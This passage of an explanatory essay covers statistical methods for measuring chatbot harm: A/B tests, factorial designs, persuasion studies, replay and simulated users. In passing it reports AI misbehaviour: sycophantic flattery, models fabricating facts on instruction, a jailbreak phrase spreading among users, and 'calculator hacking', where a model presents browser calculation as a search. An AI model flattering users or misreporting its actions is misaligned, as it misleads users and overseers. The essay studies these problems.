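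The company can still reasonably choose the winner, which has the best evidence behind it, but it should correct the estimated benefit. It can shrink the estimate towards zero, here by multiplying 12 by a quarter, or run a second experiment that compares only the winner with A among new users. The second experiment is more convincing because shrinking the estimate correctly depends on knowing how much the variants truly differ.

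The bias also builds up across launches. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, cites work by Lee and Shen (2018) showing that adding up the effects of only the statistically significant experiments inflates the total. A company that adds up the safety gains from its successful launches will therefore overstate how much safer its chatbot has become.

A second experiment corrects for luck but not for measuring the wrong outcome. If flattery makes users more likely to return, the candidate with the highest return rate will tend to be one of the more flattering ones. Its flattery is a real property of the model, so it would probably win again among new users. Testing more candidates makes this problem worse because it gives the company more chances to find an unusually flattering one.

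### Memory and shared feedback

Most people assigned to B have used A before. If the chatbot has a memory, B will answer them using notes from conversations with A, which is one form of carry-over. This could matter, because OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Suppose A flatters people in 10% of its replies, while B does so in 4% when its notes come from its own conversations and 7% when they come from A's. The experiment would initially show a drop of three points, but the drop would grow to six once B's notes came from its own conversations.

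Carry-over of this kind should be weaker among new accounts, so the team can analyse them separately to see whether the effect differs. It can also run the experiment until newer notes have replaced most of the old ones. The team should compare the groups' harm rates in the month before B started, when they ought to match, to detect carry-over from a previous experiment. Microsoft lists carry-over among the causes of unequal groups.

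Users can affect each other during an experiment. Suppose the harm rate is 0.15% for model A and 0.21% for model B when each is used alone. Some of B's users discover a phrase that gets past its refusals and post it online. A's users try the phrase, it sometimes works, and A's rate rises to 0.18%. The measured difference is now 0.03 percentage points, half the true difference of 0.06.

A rise in A's harm rate after the experiment begins may mean that B is affecting A's users, though the season or the news could also explain it. A better check is to give B to 1% of users in some regions and 50% in others, choosing the regions at random. If A's harm rate is higher where B is common, the variants are interfering with each other. Assigning whole regions or organisations to one variant reduces the problem but requires more users.

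The groups can also affect each other through training. GPT-5's router, which picks a model for each query, learns partly from which replies people prefer. If A and B share such a router, and B's users reward flattery, the router may start choosing more flattering replies for A's users too. The two groups would become more alike, so the experiment would understate the difference between the variants. Jeunen makes this point about variants that learn from each other's users.

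Freezing the router avoids this. If the product needs a router that keeps learning, the team can give each group its own copy and train it only on that group's feedback. The groups then need to be the same size. If B's copy learned from only 1% of users, it would improve more slowly than the copy that learned from the other 99%, and B would look worse than it would be after launch.

Feedback from an experiment can also affect later models. If a company trains its next default model on thumbs up that users gave to a flattering variant, the new model may pick up some of the flattery, even if the company has withdrawn the variant. Later experiments would then use a more flattering model as their baseline. To prevent this, the company has to record which variant each piece of feedback is about and discard feedback on the variants it withdraws.

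### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour before each launch and to treat issues such as deception, poor reliability and personality problems as reasons to block it. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

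There is good evidence that OpenAI expanded its tests. The GPT-5 results from August 2025 include measurements of sycophancy both offline and among users. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. On difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders judged that the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for the October version. For emotional reliance, the figures were 50% and 97%. Because these conversations were chosen to be hard, the August figures exaggerate how often the model failed in ordinary use. But they show that GPT-5 launched with serious weaknesses that the earlier standard tests didn't cover.

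OpenAI's later reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 cover emotional reliance and mental health but give no separate score for sycophancy. They do list areas where a new model did worse than the old one, roughly as OpenAI promised. Outsiders still can't judge most of these scores. Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI named the categories in its main safety benchmark but otherwise gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmark tests.

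It is much harder to tell whether bad behaviour now blocks launches. OpenAI publishes these reports for models it releases, so if it cancelled a launch over a model's personality, there would probably be no public record. The released models show only that worse results don't automatically stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite its weaker results on emotional reliance, noting that it still did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant.

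The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is a closer parallel to HH, because both launched with a favourable result from live users and a worrying one from another kind of test. OpenAI released the update even though it scored lower in simulated conversations about self-harm, citing the reassuring result from online experimentation. But this experiment measured harmful replies directly, which is an improvement on measuring whether people liked the model.

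The disagreement between offline and online tests remains unexplained. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised to investigate why its results differed between the two. The August report on GPT-5.6 repeats that promise but gives no findings.

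## Separating capability from the other differences between variants

An experiment comparing variants A and B measures only one overall difference in harm, even if the variants differ in many ways. To learn how much of that difference comes from capability, a company has to give users more than two variants and vary capability separately from the other attributes.

### A two-by-two design

Suppose a company makes two choices, whether to raise capability and whether to add safety training, and builds all four combinations. It assigns users to the four variants at random and counts cases of harm per 1,000 users:

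| | Baseline safety training | More safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline capability | 5 | 3 |
| More capability | 6 | 4 |

The capability upgrade added one case of harm and safety training removed two, so a company that built only the baseline and the fully upgraded variant would see harm fall from 5 to 4. It might wrongly conclude that both upgrades had helped a little. If it then upgraded only capability in its next product, harm would rise from 5 to 6.

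With all four variants, the company can estimate each effect twice and take the average:

capability = ½[(6 − 5) + (4 − 3)] = +1

safety training = ½[(3 − 5) + (4 − 6)] = −2

interaction = (4 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 0

The interaction is the change in capability's effect when safety training is added. Here it is zero, so the effects of capability and safety training add up. If the fully upgraded variant had caused 2.5 cases, capability would have added one case on its own but removed half a case when combined with the extra safety training. The average of those two effects would not describe capability's effect in either situation.

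Whether capability and safety training interact can depend on the scale. In the table, capability raises harm by 20% at baseline safety training and by 33% with more safety training, but it adds the same number of cases at both levels. They therefore interact when harm is compared in ratios, but not when it is compared in cases. A company deciding how many people it is willing to harm should usually look at cases.

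The design needs fewer users than two separate experiments because every user counts towards both effects. With 50,000 users per variant, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 cases per 1,000 for each effect and 1.2 for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. The company needs about 35,000 users per variant for an 80% chance of detecting capability's effect of one case per 1,000, and about 140,000 for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

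The company needs to build the fourth variant to test whether there is an interaction. It can predict the fourth result from the other three, as 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, but only by assuming that there is none. *Causal aggregation* (2021) notes that randomising all the variables jointly can recover their interactions, and proposes a way to combine experiments that each randomise one variable. A prediction that assumed no interaction may have failed for OpenAI's April 2025 update.

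Each further attribute doubles the number of variants, so five attributes require 32. A well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate each attribute's effect and every pairwise interaction, if interactions among three or more attributes are negligible.

### Building the four variants

Randomly assigning users can't guarantee that making a model more capable changed only its capability. Suppose the company trains a larger base model and puts it through the same safety training. That training may work better on the larger model, and then two variants in the same column of the table will have different safety scores.

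The company could give the variants the same safety training and accept that their safety scores differ, or it could adjust the training until the scores match. Keeping the training the same is more useful for planning the next model, because the estimate then includes any effect of capability on how well safety training works. Matching the scores removes that effect. It also equalises only what the safety test measures, and some of that may be capability.

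Both upgrades can also have side effects. A larger model may reply more slowly, and safety training may make a model sound colder. The company can easily equalise speed by delaying the faster variants' replies. Tone is harder to equalise, because an instruction to sound friendlier may also change the content of the replies.

Random variation in training is another source of error. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models, so with only one run per recipe, the company can't separate this variation from the recipe's effect. If the harm rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 cases per 1,000, the margin of error on capability's effect is about one case per 1,000, even with unlimited users. Four runs of each recipe would halve that margin.

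### Persuasion across 19 models

I know of no company that has published a full design of this kind with harm among users as the outcome. The closest large study is about political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most participants in the treatment groups talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

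Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

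To study scale, the researchers compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. They fine-tuned ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families in the same way, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other seven, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, had whatever post-training their developers had given them.

The researchers also ran their own two-by-two experiment on a small and a large Llama model. One factor was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other was a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

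These are the main results, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the effects of scale:

| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, uniform post-training | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | +5.02 (2.34 to 7.75) |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own post-training | +0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | −2.56 (−9.80 to 4.54) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
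| Adding the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Adding supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 (p = 0.23) | +4.89 |

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when post-training was uniform, but neither pattern was reliable when models had their developers' own post-training. The slopes for persuasion were statistically distinguishable between the two groups, so differences in post-training probably hid an effect of scale, as they could in any panel of released models. But the developer-tuned group had only seven models and a narrower range of compute, which also helps explain its wide intervals.

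The two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. By the estimates Hackenburg and colleagues used, both had the same pretraining compute, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single change, since OpenAI could have changed many things between August and March.

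In the two-by-two design, the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and less accurate, while supervised fine-tuning made them more accurate without detectably changing persuasion. Testing only a variant with both would have shown a gain in persuasion and a modest gain in accuracy, without revealing that the reward model reduced accuracy. The interaction for persuasion was not significant (p = 0.558), but calculations from the reported p-values suggest that the data were compatible with an interaction of about one point, nearly half the reward model's effect on persuasion.

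The reward model did much less for models with developers' own post-training, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies may have been more alike, leaving less to choose from. So the effect of even this fairly narrow change varied between models.

### What chance decided and what it didn't

Each participant was randomly assigned a model, a post-training method and a prompt, and whether the model received personal information about them was also random. A difference in outcomes between any two of these conditions is therefore a causal effect, though dropout could bias the comparison.

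Scale was not randomised in this study, so bigger models also had different pretraining data and sometimes came from a different family. The Qwen models were trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion tokens and the Llama models on about 15 trillion, and the two uniformly tuned models with the most compute were both Llamas. It is mildly reassuring that Llama 8B and Qwen 32B, which had almost the same compute, made accurate claims at similar rates (69.0% and 70.7%).

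The slope also varies with scale, even under uniform post-training. In the first experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 26 points between Qwen's 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, with about 23 times the compute. From Qwen 14B to Llama 405B, it rose by less than three points with about 108 times the compute. The average of five points per tenfold increase in compute depends heavily on very small models that got most things wrong.

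Post-training affected accuracy even when the base model was the same. After the researchers' uniform tuning, 73.8% of Qwen 72B's claims were accurate, compared with 82.5% for the developer's own chat version.

The participants also differed from ordinary chatbot users. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid a fixed fee to anyone who stayed for at least two turns. Weighting the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education left the main results essentially unchanged. But weighting can't show what happens when people choose the topic themselves, aren't paid and can leave at any point, or when nobody has told the model to persuade them.

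Few participants dropped out after assignment, but the dropout rate varied between groups. In the first experiment, 10.6% of those who got the smallest Qwen model gave no final rating, compared with 3.1% of the control group. The researchers repeated the analysis using the original opinions of those who dropped out as their final ones, and the main findings held.

### Does inaccuracy persuade?

The conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Perhaps false claims are more convincing, or perhaps whatever makes a model persuasive also makes it more prone to error.

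Randomising prompts does not show whether persuasion and inaccuracy are causally linked. The most persuasive of the eight prompts told the model to provide lots of facts and evidence. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The prompt increased persuasion and reduced accuracy, but it could have done so without either change causing the other.

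Product teams face the same difficulty. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) gives the example of promoted listings on a shopping site, which can draw clicks away from ordinary search results. An A/B test measures the total effect of changing the listings on sales, but not how much of that effect came from the lost clicks. The paper proposes separating the two with causal mediation analysis. Because clicks on ordinary results were not themselves randomised, the analysis has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both those clicks and sales.

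A more direct approach is to change inaccuracy itself. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to argue with facts in one arm, and to also make some of them up in another. In the second arm, the share of accurate claims was 2.51 points lower and persuasion was 0.73 points lower, with an interval for the change in persuasion from −1.74 to +0.28.

If inaccuracy explained the whole gap in persuasion between the two versions of GPT-4o, each extra percentage point of inaccurate claims would add 3.50 / 12.53 = 0.28 points of persuasion. The instruction to fabricate should then have added about 0.7 points, which lies outside the interval.

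This is reasonable evidence that inaccuracy mostly accompanied persuasion instead of causing it, though it comes from one model and a small change in accuracy. If the change was as small as 0.72 points, which is possible, the expected gain in persuasion would have been only 0.2, and the experiment could easily have missed it. An instruction to deceive may also alter a model's tone or confidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked across all their conditions and, after accounting for the total number of claims, found no experiment in which more inaccurate claims went with significantly more persuasion.

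### Changing one trait by fine-tuning

Researchers without millions of users can still study what training does to a model. They take a finished model, train it further to change one trait, and run capability and safety tests on both versions. The two versions share a base model and nearly all their post-training.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. Then they fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations.

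The warm models' error rate on four sets of factual and medical questions was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

A developer who ran only standard capability and refusal tests would have missed most of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals.

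Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. This control is the best part of the study because it makes it hard to attribute the study's results to the training process or the choice of conversations.

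Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Because the training itself changed reply length, the adjusted figure isn't a clean estimate of any effect. Still, the small reduction makes length an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The meaning of "warmth" here is less clear, because Ibrahim and colleagues' definition included empathy, informal language and validating language. A model trained on replies that validate people may learn to validate their mistakes, which would be an effect of only one part of the warm style. They also acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects, so a company that adjusts tone by instruction may also change accuracy.

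Newer work suggests that the choice of training data matters a great deal. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady refusal rates Ibrahim and colleagues found, because a model can refuse a blunt request and still comply with a disguised one.

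Cheung and Yang then asked whether the weakness comes from warmth or from how researchers build the training data. They rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, so the model saw warmth without an agreeable user. If different ways of teaching warmth have different effects on safety, then warmth is like total cholesterol in Spirtes and Scheines's example, and anyone reporting "the effect of warmth" needs to specify how the model was taught it.

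These studies address a version of the engineer's training question, but they don't measure harm among users. A company could measure this harm by randomly assigning each user the original, warm or cold version of one model. Comparing warm with cold would show the effect of the style, and comparing cold with the original would show whether the extra training mattered.

### Using many variants at once

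Large companies test so many variants that they may be able to estimate an attribute's effect without building new variants for the purpose. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) describes a video site that wants to know how watching funny videos affects its users. Any test that promotes funny videos also changes how many short or serious ones people watch. This is sometimes called a "fat hand" intervention, because it changes several things at once.

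They analyse many tests together and treat each test group as an instrument, meaning something as good as random that affects the outcome only by changing the attribute of interest. When the groups are the same size, the company can plot the rate of harm among each variant's users against the average share of flattering replies they received, then fit a line across the variants. The slope is the extra harm per extra point of flattery. Random assignment largely averages out users' own traits.

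This plot has one point per variant, not one per user. Suppose the average harm rate is 5 cases per 1,000 users, and each percentage point of flattery adds 0.10 cases per 1,000. Suppose also that flattery has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across variants, and that the variants' other differences scatter their harm rates around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 cases per 1,000.

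| Variants | Users per variant | 95% margin around a slope of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100,000 | 0.074 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 0.068 |
| 48 | 25,000 | 0.039 |

Ten times as many users barely help. Spreading the original 1.2 million users over four times as many variants nearly halves the margin.

In the persuasion study, for example, the number of factual claims a model made correlated with persuasion at 0.77 across eight prompts, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99 despite tens of thousands of conversations. The slope was more precise, at 0.30 points of persuasion per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38).

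The company can interpret such a slope as the effect of the attribute only if it assumes that variants affect the outcome through that attribute alone. Prompts that tell a model to listen first or to tell stories change much more than the number of claims it makes. Flattering variants may also refuse less, and if that adds 0.04 cases for every point of flattery, the estimated slope will converge to 0.14 instead of the true 0.10. Adding more variants of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

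With many variants, it can be enough to make the weaker assumption that any other differences that affect harm are unrelated to flattery across the variants. This is more plausible when a team varied many things independently than when it made every variant by the same method, applied more strongly each time.

The company can also measure the other differences between variants and include them in the regression. Peysakhovich and Eckles note that this requires at least as many instruments as attributes, and that the instruments must move the attributes independently. To separate capability, safety training, tone and speed, a company would need at least five variants, which give four independent contrasts. With only five, no contrasts would be left for estimating the error, so in practice it would need many more. Unmeasured attributes would still be a problem.

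Small groups cause a different bias. Distressed users may draw more flattery from any variant and also come to more harm, and in a small group the number of distressed users varies by chance. The groups that happen to have more of them will show both more flattery and more harm. As the number of variants grows, the error in the slope approaches

γψ(σ_U²/n) / (ψ²σ_U²/n + σ_ε²/n + σ_Z²),

where n is the number of users per variant, and ψ and γ are the effects of distress on flattery and on harm. The variances are those of distress (σ_U²), of everything else that makes flattery differ between users (σ_ε²), and of the true differences in flattery between variants (σ_Z²).

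If flattery is harmless, σ_Z² is 0.001 and the other quantities apart from n are 1, the estimated slope with 1,000 users per variant tends towards 0.33 instead of zero, however many variants the company adds. With 100,000 users per variant, the error is only 0.01.

Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce this bias by discarding groups in which the attribute moved no more than chance would explain. Using less data can improve the estimate because differences in the discarded groups mostly reflect who happened to be in them. In simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook, this did better than the standard method. For a chatbot company, a few large changes to an attribute may therefore be more informative than hundreds of tiny ones.

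### One attribute of a reply

The same problem exists within a single reply. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) distinguishes the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from the isolated effect, which keeps the mix of other language the same whether or not the attribute is present.

Suppose 80% of flattering replies also endorse the user's mistaken belief, compared with 30% of other replies. Endorsing the belief makes a reader 20 percentage points more likely to keep it, and flattery alone adds 5 points. If researchers assign replies to readers at random, those shown flattering replies will be 5 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 15 points more likely to keep the belief. This is the natural effect, a real causal effect of showing people that kind of reply, but it is larger than the isolated effect of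 flattery, which is 5 points.

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect of an attribute by reweighting the texts so that those with and without it match in everything else, and combining this with a model that predicts readers' responses. The estimate is sound if either part is right, but both depend on a numerical summary of "everything else", which always leaves something out.

A more detailed summary leaves out less, but it can make the attribute too easy to guess from the rest of the text. Few flattering and unflattering replies are then otherwise alike, and a handful of unusual texts can dominate the result. Lin and colleagues therefore report how much explanatory power the summary could be missing before the estimated effect changed sign.

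If every flattering reply endorsed the mistaken belief and no other reply did, no weighting could separate flattery from endorsement. Variants A and B have the same problem because their differences always occur together. For some attributes, a team can create the missing combinations by editing replies, for instance by removing the praise from B's replies while leaving the advice unchanged. But editing can't show what a less capable B would have advised.

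## Combining usage logs with a small experiment

A team may have logs of millions of conversations but permission to randomise only 1% of its traffic. In the logs, users chose their own variant, so a plain comparison can make a protective variant look dangerous. The randomised conversations avoid that bias but may be too few to show a difference. Jin and Syrgkanis work out what each source can contribute and add a third, replay, which means running each variant on stored conversations to see what it would have replied.

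### What replay and an experiment identify

The causal graph has these arrows, plus an observed context:

user's hidden state → variant chosen → reply → outcome

user's hidden state → outcome

The context is everything the variant receives, such as the user's message, the company's instructions and any retrieved documents. The hidden state is what the company can't see, such as the user's mood or expertise. There is no arrow from the hidden state to the reply, because the variant receives only the context. There is also no arrow from the variant to the outcome, because the variant affects the outcome only through its reply, and its name and reputation have no effect of their own.

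| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | replies and outcomes for many users | a fair choice of variant |
| Small experiment | replies and outcomes under random assignment | size |
| Replay | each variant's reply to any stored context | outcomes, since no user sees the replies |

The main theorem is that the experiment and replay together identify each variant's value, meaning the mean outcome if everyone used it. Let r(x, m) be the mean outcome in the experiment among users with context x who received reply m. The value of variant a in context x is then

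q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the replies M that a generates in context x,

and its overall value is the average of q(X, a) over all contexts X.

The proof starts from random assignment, which ensures that a user's hidden state doesn't affect which variant they get. Given the context and the variant, the hidden state doesn't affect the reply either. So the users who received a particular reply have the same mix of hidden states as everyone else with that context, and r(x, m) is free of self-selection.

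Step two applies r to a hypothetical setting in which everyone uses variant a. This requires the same reply to have the same effect on the same kind of user in both settings.

Step three uses replay. If replay produces each reply as often as variant a would in live use, averaging r over the replayed replies gives q(x, a). The experiment must also cover the kinds of reply that replay produces, because r is undefined for kinds the experiment doesn't cover.

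The last step averages over contexts, which gives the overall value as long as the contexts in the experiment are typical of the users the team cares about. The proof does not use the logs.

In this invented example, users ask whether to stop taking a medicine. Variant A tells them to see a doctor first in 60% of its replies, and variant B does so in 90%. A fifth of the users are vulnerable. Of the vulnerable users, 3% come to harm if they get that advice and 9% if they don't. For the other users, the rates are 0.5% and 1.5%. In the logs, 80% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others chose B.

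| Method | Harm rate for A | Harm rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison in the logs | 1.16% | 2.10% |
| Replay, scoring replies from the logs | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| Replay, scoring replies from the experiment | 1.80% | 1.20% |

Only the bottom row is right. The middle row understates the benefit of B because the logs make the advice look less protective than it is. Vulnerable people made up 24% of the logged users who got the advice and 11% of those who didn't.

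A plain comparison of the randomised groups would also give the right answer, but in this example replay makes the estimate more precise. Replay shows almost exactly how often each variant gives the advice, and the team can use data from every user in the experiment, whichever variant they had, to estimate the effect of the advice. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team needs about 1,300 users per group with replay, instead of 6,400 without it.

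That saving depends on sorting replies correctly. If B's advice is also more alarming than A's, and alarm changes what people do, treating the two as the same reply gives a biased estimate. The theorem avoids this by using the full text of the reply. But a team will rarely see the same full text twice, so it has to predict outcomes from features of the text, and a poor prediction can reintroduce bias.

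### What the logs add

Logs can make those predictions more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimator that use logs in different ways. In one test, each estimator had to recommend one of 20 summarisation systems for each news article in a set. A language model had already judged one stored summary of each article from each system. Regret is how much worse the recommended summary was than the best available one. The table shows each method's average rank across 48 settings and how far its regret exceeded that of the best method in each setting.

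| Estimator | How it uses the logs | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | pools them with the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Logs only | for everything | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | not at all | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | for a first prediction, which the experiment corrects | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | for a first prediction, which the pooled data correct | 4.40 | 24.0% |
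| Representation | to choose which features of the text to keep | 5.62 | 77.6% |

CVCI comes from *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025). It chooses the prediction rule that minimises

(1 − λ) × error in the experiment + λ × error in the logs.

The version used here sets λ by holding out some systems' experimental results and choosing the value that predicts them best. If the logs are misleading, λ should come out near zero. In one example in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, the raw observational data was of little use, but after adjustment for known differences between people, λ averaged 0.77.

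The ranking of the six methods is less certain than it looks in the table. With 20 randomised outcomes, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged outcomes and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. This method ignores the logs, so the difference must be due to chance, and it is larger than many of the gaps between the leading methods.

The experiment is still worth running, even though using logs alone came second. Jin and Syrgkanis built both the logs and the experiment by resampling stored results, so they chose how strong the confounding would be. Confounding could be much stronger in a company's own logs, and the company couldn't tell from the logs alone.

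A second test used stored fixes for software bugs. The outcome depended on both whether a fix worked and qualities such as its size and focus. The representation method did well when those qualities had most of the weight, but once success had more than about a quarter of it, the methods that relied on logged outcomes did better. The features that the representation method kept explained 35% of the variation in the outcome when success didn't count, and only 8% when success had its full weight. Something similar could easily happen with safety, because a team that uses thumbs-up ratings to decide which features of a reply matter may discard the ones that make it dangerous.

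The experiment can also correct an estimate that has already been calculated. The team predicts the outcome for each randomised user. For each variant, it then averages the prediction errors among that variant's users and adds the average to the variant's estimated value. On the summarisation data, this "doubly robust" correction reduced the typical error of the logs-only estimates from 0.048 to 0.039, but nearly doubled that of the experiment-only estimates, from 0.084 to 0.161. With only a few hundred randomised outcomes, the noise the correction adds can outweigh the bias it removes.

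### Replay at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried replay on a large scale, but without the experiment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers graded live conversations in the same way. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data.

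When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, covers only kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error in the predicted rates as a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

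The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the results with its live replies. The model and conversations were the same but the results differed, so the replay software must have behaved differently from the live product. Any team can run this check to test the assumption at step three of the proof. Here, that assumption failed for some behaviours.

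Replay shows only what a model does. To learn what a bad reply does to people, a team still needs outcomes from users.

### Conversations with several turns

The theorem covers a single reply, and Jin and Syrgkanis say it doesn't extend to longer exchanges. Suppose an anxious user and a calm one open with the same question and get the same answer. The anxious user then writes something different, so the next reply is different too. The conversation as a whole therefore depends on the user's hidden state, and the first step of the proof no longer holds.

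Treating each turn as a fresh context doesn't solve this, because by the fifth turn the context contains four earlier replies from whichever variant the user had. Running B on the fifth turn of a conversation with A shows how B would respond after four replies from A, but after launch B will be following its own replies.

Users react to what a model tells them. *PersonaForge* (2026), which builds simulated users for testing AI agents, reports that real users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations with altered assistant replies, and states that its estimates exclude any change those replies would have caused in the user's later messages. Fixed scripts can also make a test easier. In *TurnFlow* (2026), scores were 7 points higher when templates supplied the user's information than when a simulated user responded to the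 model.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from early attempts to simulate several turns. This is somewhat reassuring for misbehaviour that graders can see in a single reply, but much less so for emotional dependence or delusions, which can build up as the user and the chatbot respond to each other. To measure these, the team should randomise users and compare the groups directly, which requires no assumption about how replies arise.

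### Uneven improvement within one version

Some teams can't randomise because everyone gets the new version on the same day. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes comparing users of the same version who do different things with it. A new version may be much better at one task than at another, so programmers and novelists using the same model can experience different quality.

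For each user, the quality they experience is

the sum over tasks of (share of past use spent on the task) × (the version's quality score on the task).

The analyst then subtracts the average for that version, which removes anything that affected all users at the launch, such as press coverage. The shares come from an earlier period and stay fixed, because people may move towards tasks that have improved.

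Suppose one user spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on creative writing, and another does the reverse. Tribbia's simulated final version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for writing, so the first user experiences an average quality of 4.28 and the second 3.90. If better quality makes people return, the first user should be active on more days.

Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with a known effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of being active. The estimates recovered 81% to 88% of that effect. They recovered 62% when current shares were used instead of earlier ones, and 63% when the version each person had was ignored.

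The shortfall arose because a few weeks of use give only a noisy measure of a person's habits. Shares from different periods correlated at 0.861 on average, and dividing the estimate of 0.876 by this figure gives 1.017, with a 95% interval from 0.915 to 1.109. But the same correction made two other estimates worse. It moved the estimate for session length from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.400, and raised the estimate for the risk of leaving the product from 136% to 158% of the true value. With real data, the true effect is unknown, so the analyst would have to know in advance whether the correction suited the outcome.

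The more serious problem is that the method assumes the users' task mix isn't itself confounded. After allowing for subscription type and earlier engagement, programmers and novelists must have no reason other than quality to differ in how often they return. Tribbia acknowledges that this could fail. In the simulation, coding scored 3.50 and writing 2.79 in the first version, so the gap in experienced quality between the two users above was already 0.43. By the final version it was 0.38. The comparison is therefore mostly between programmers and novelists, and the upgrade contributes little to it. If programmers open a chatbot every working day because of their jobs, the method could credit that habit to quality.

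The assumption is much less plausible for harm. A team could replace the quality scores with safety scores for each topic, but people who talk to a chatbot mainly about their mental health are at greater risk than people who use it for spreadsheets, whatever the model says.

The design does have one advantage for testing whether capability alone protects users. All the users compared have the same version, so a tone or speed that is the same for every task can't explain a difference between them.

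### Language models in place of users

A team can also reduce the randomised traffic it needs by using a language model in place of human users. The team tells the model to act as a particular kind of user, shows it one variant or the other, and records its response. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when such an experiment reveals the effect on humans.

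The simulated responses don't have to match human ones. Instead, the team uses data from real people to learn a calibration function μ(x, y), the mean human outcome among people with traits x for whom the language model gave response y. The estimated effect is

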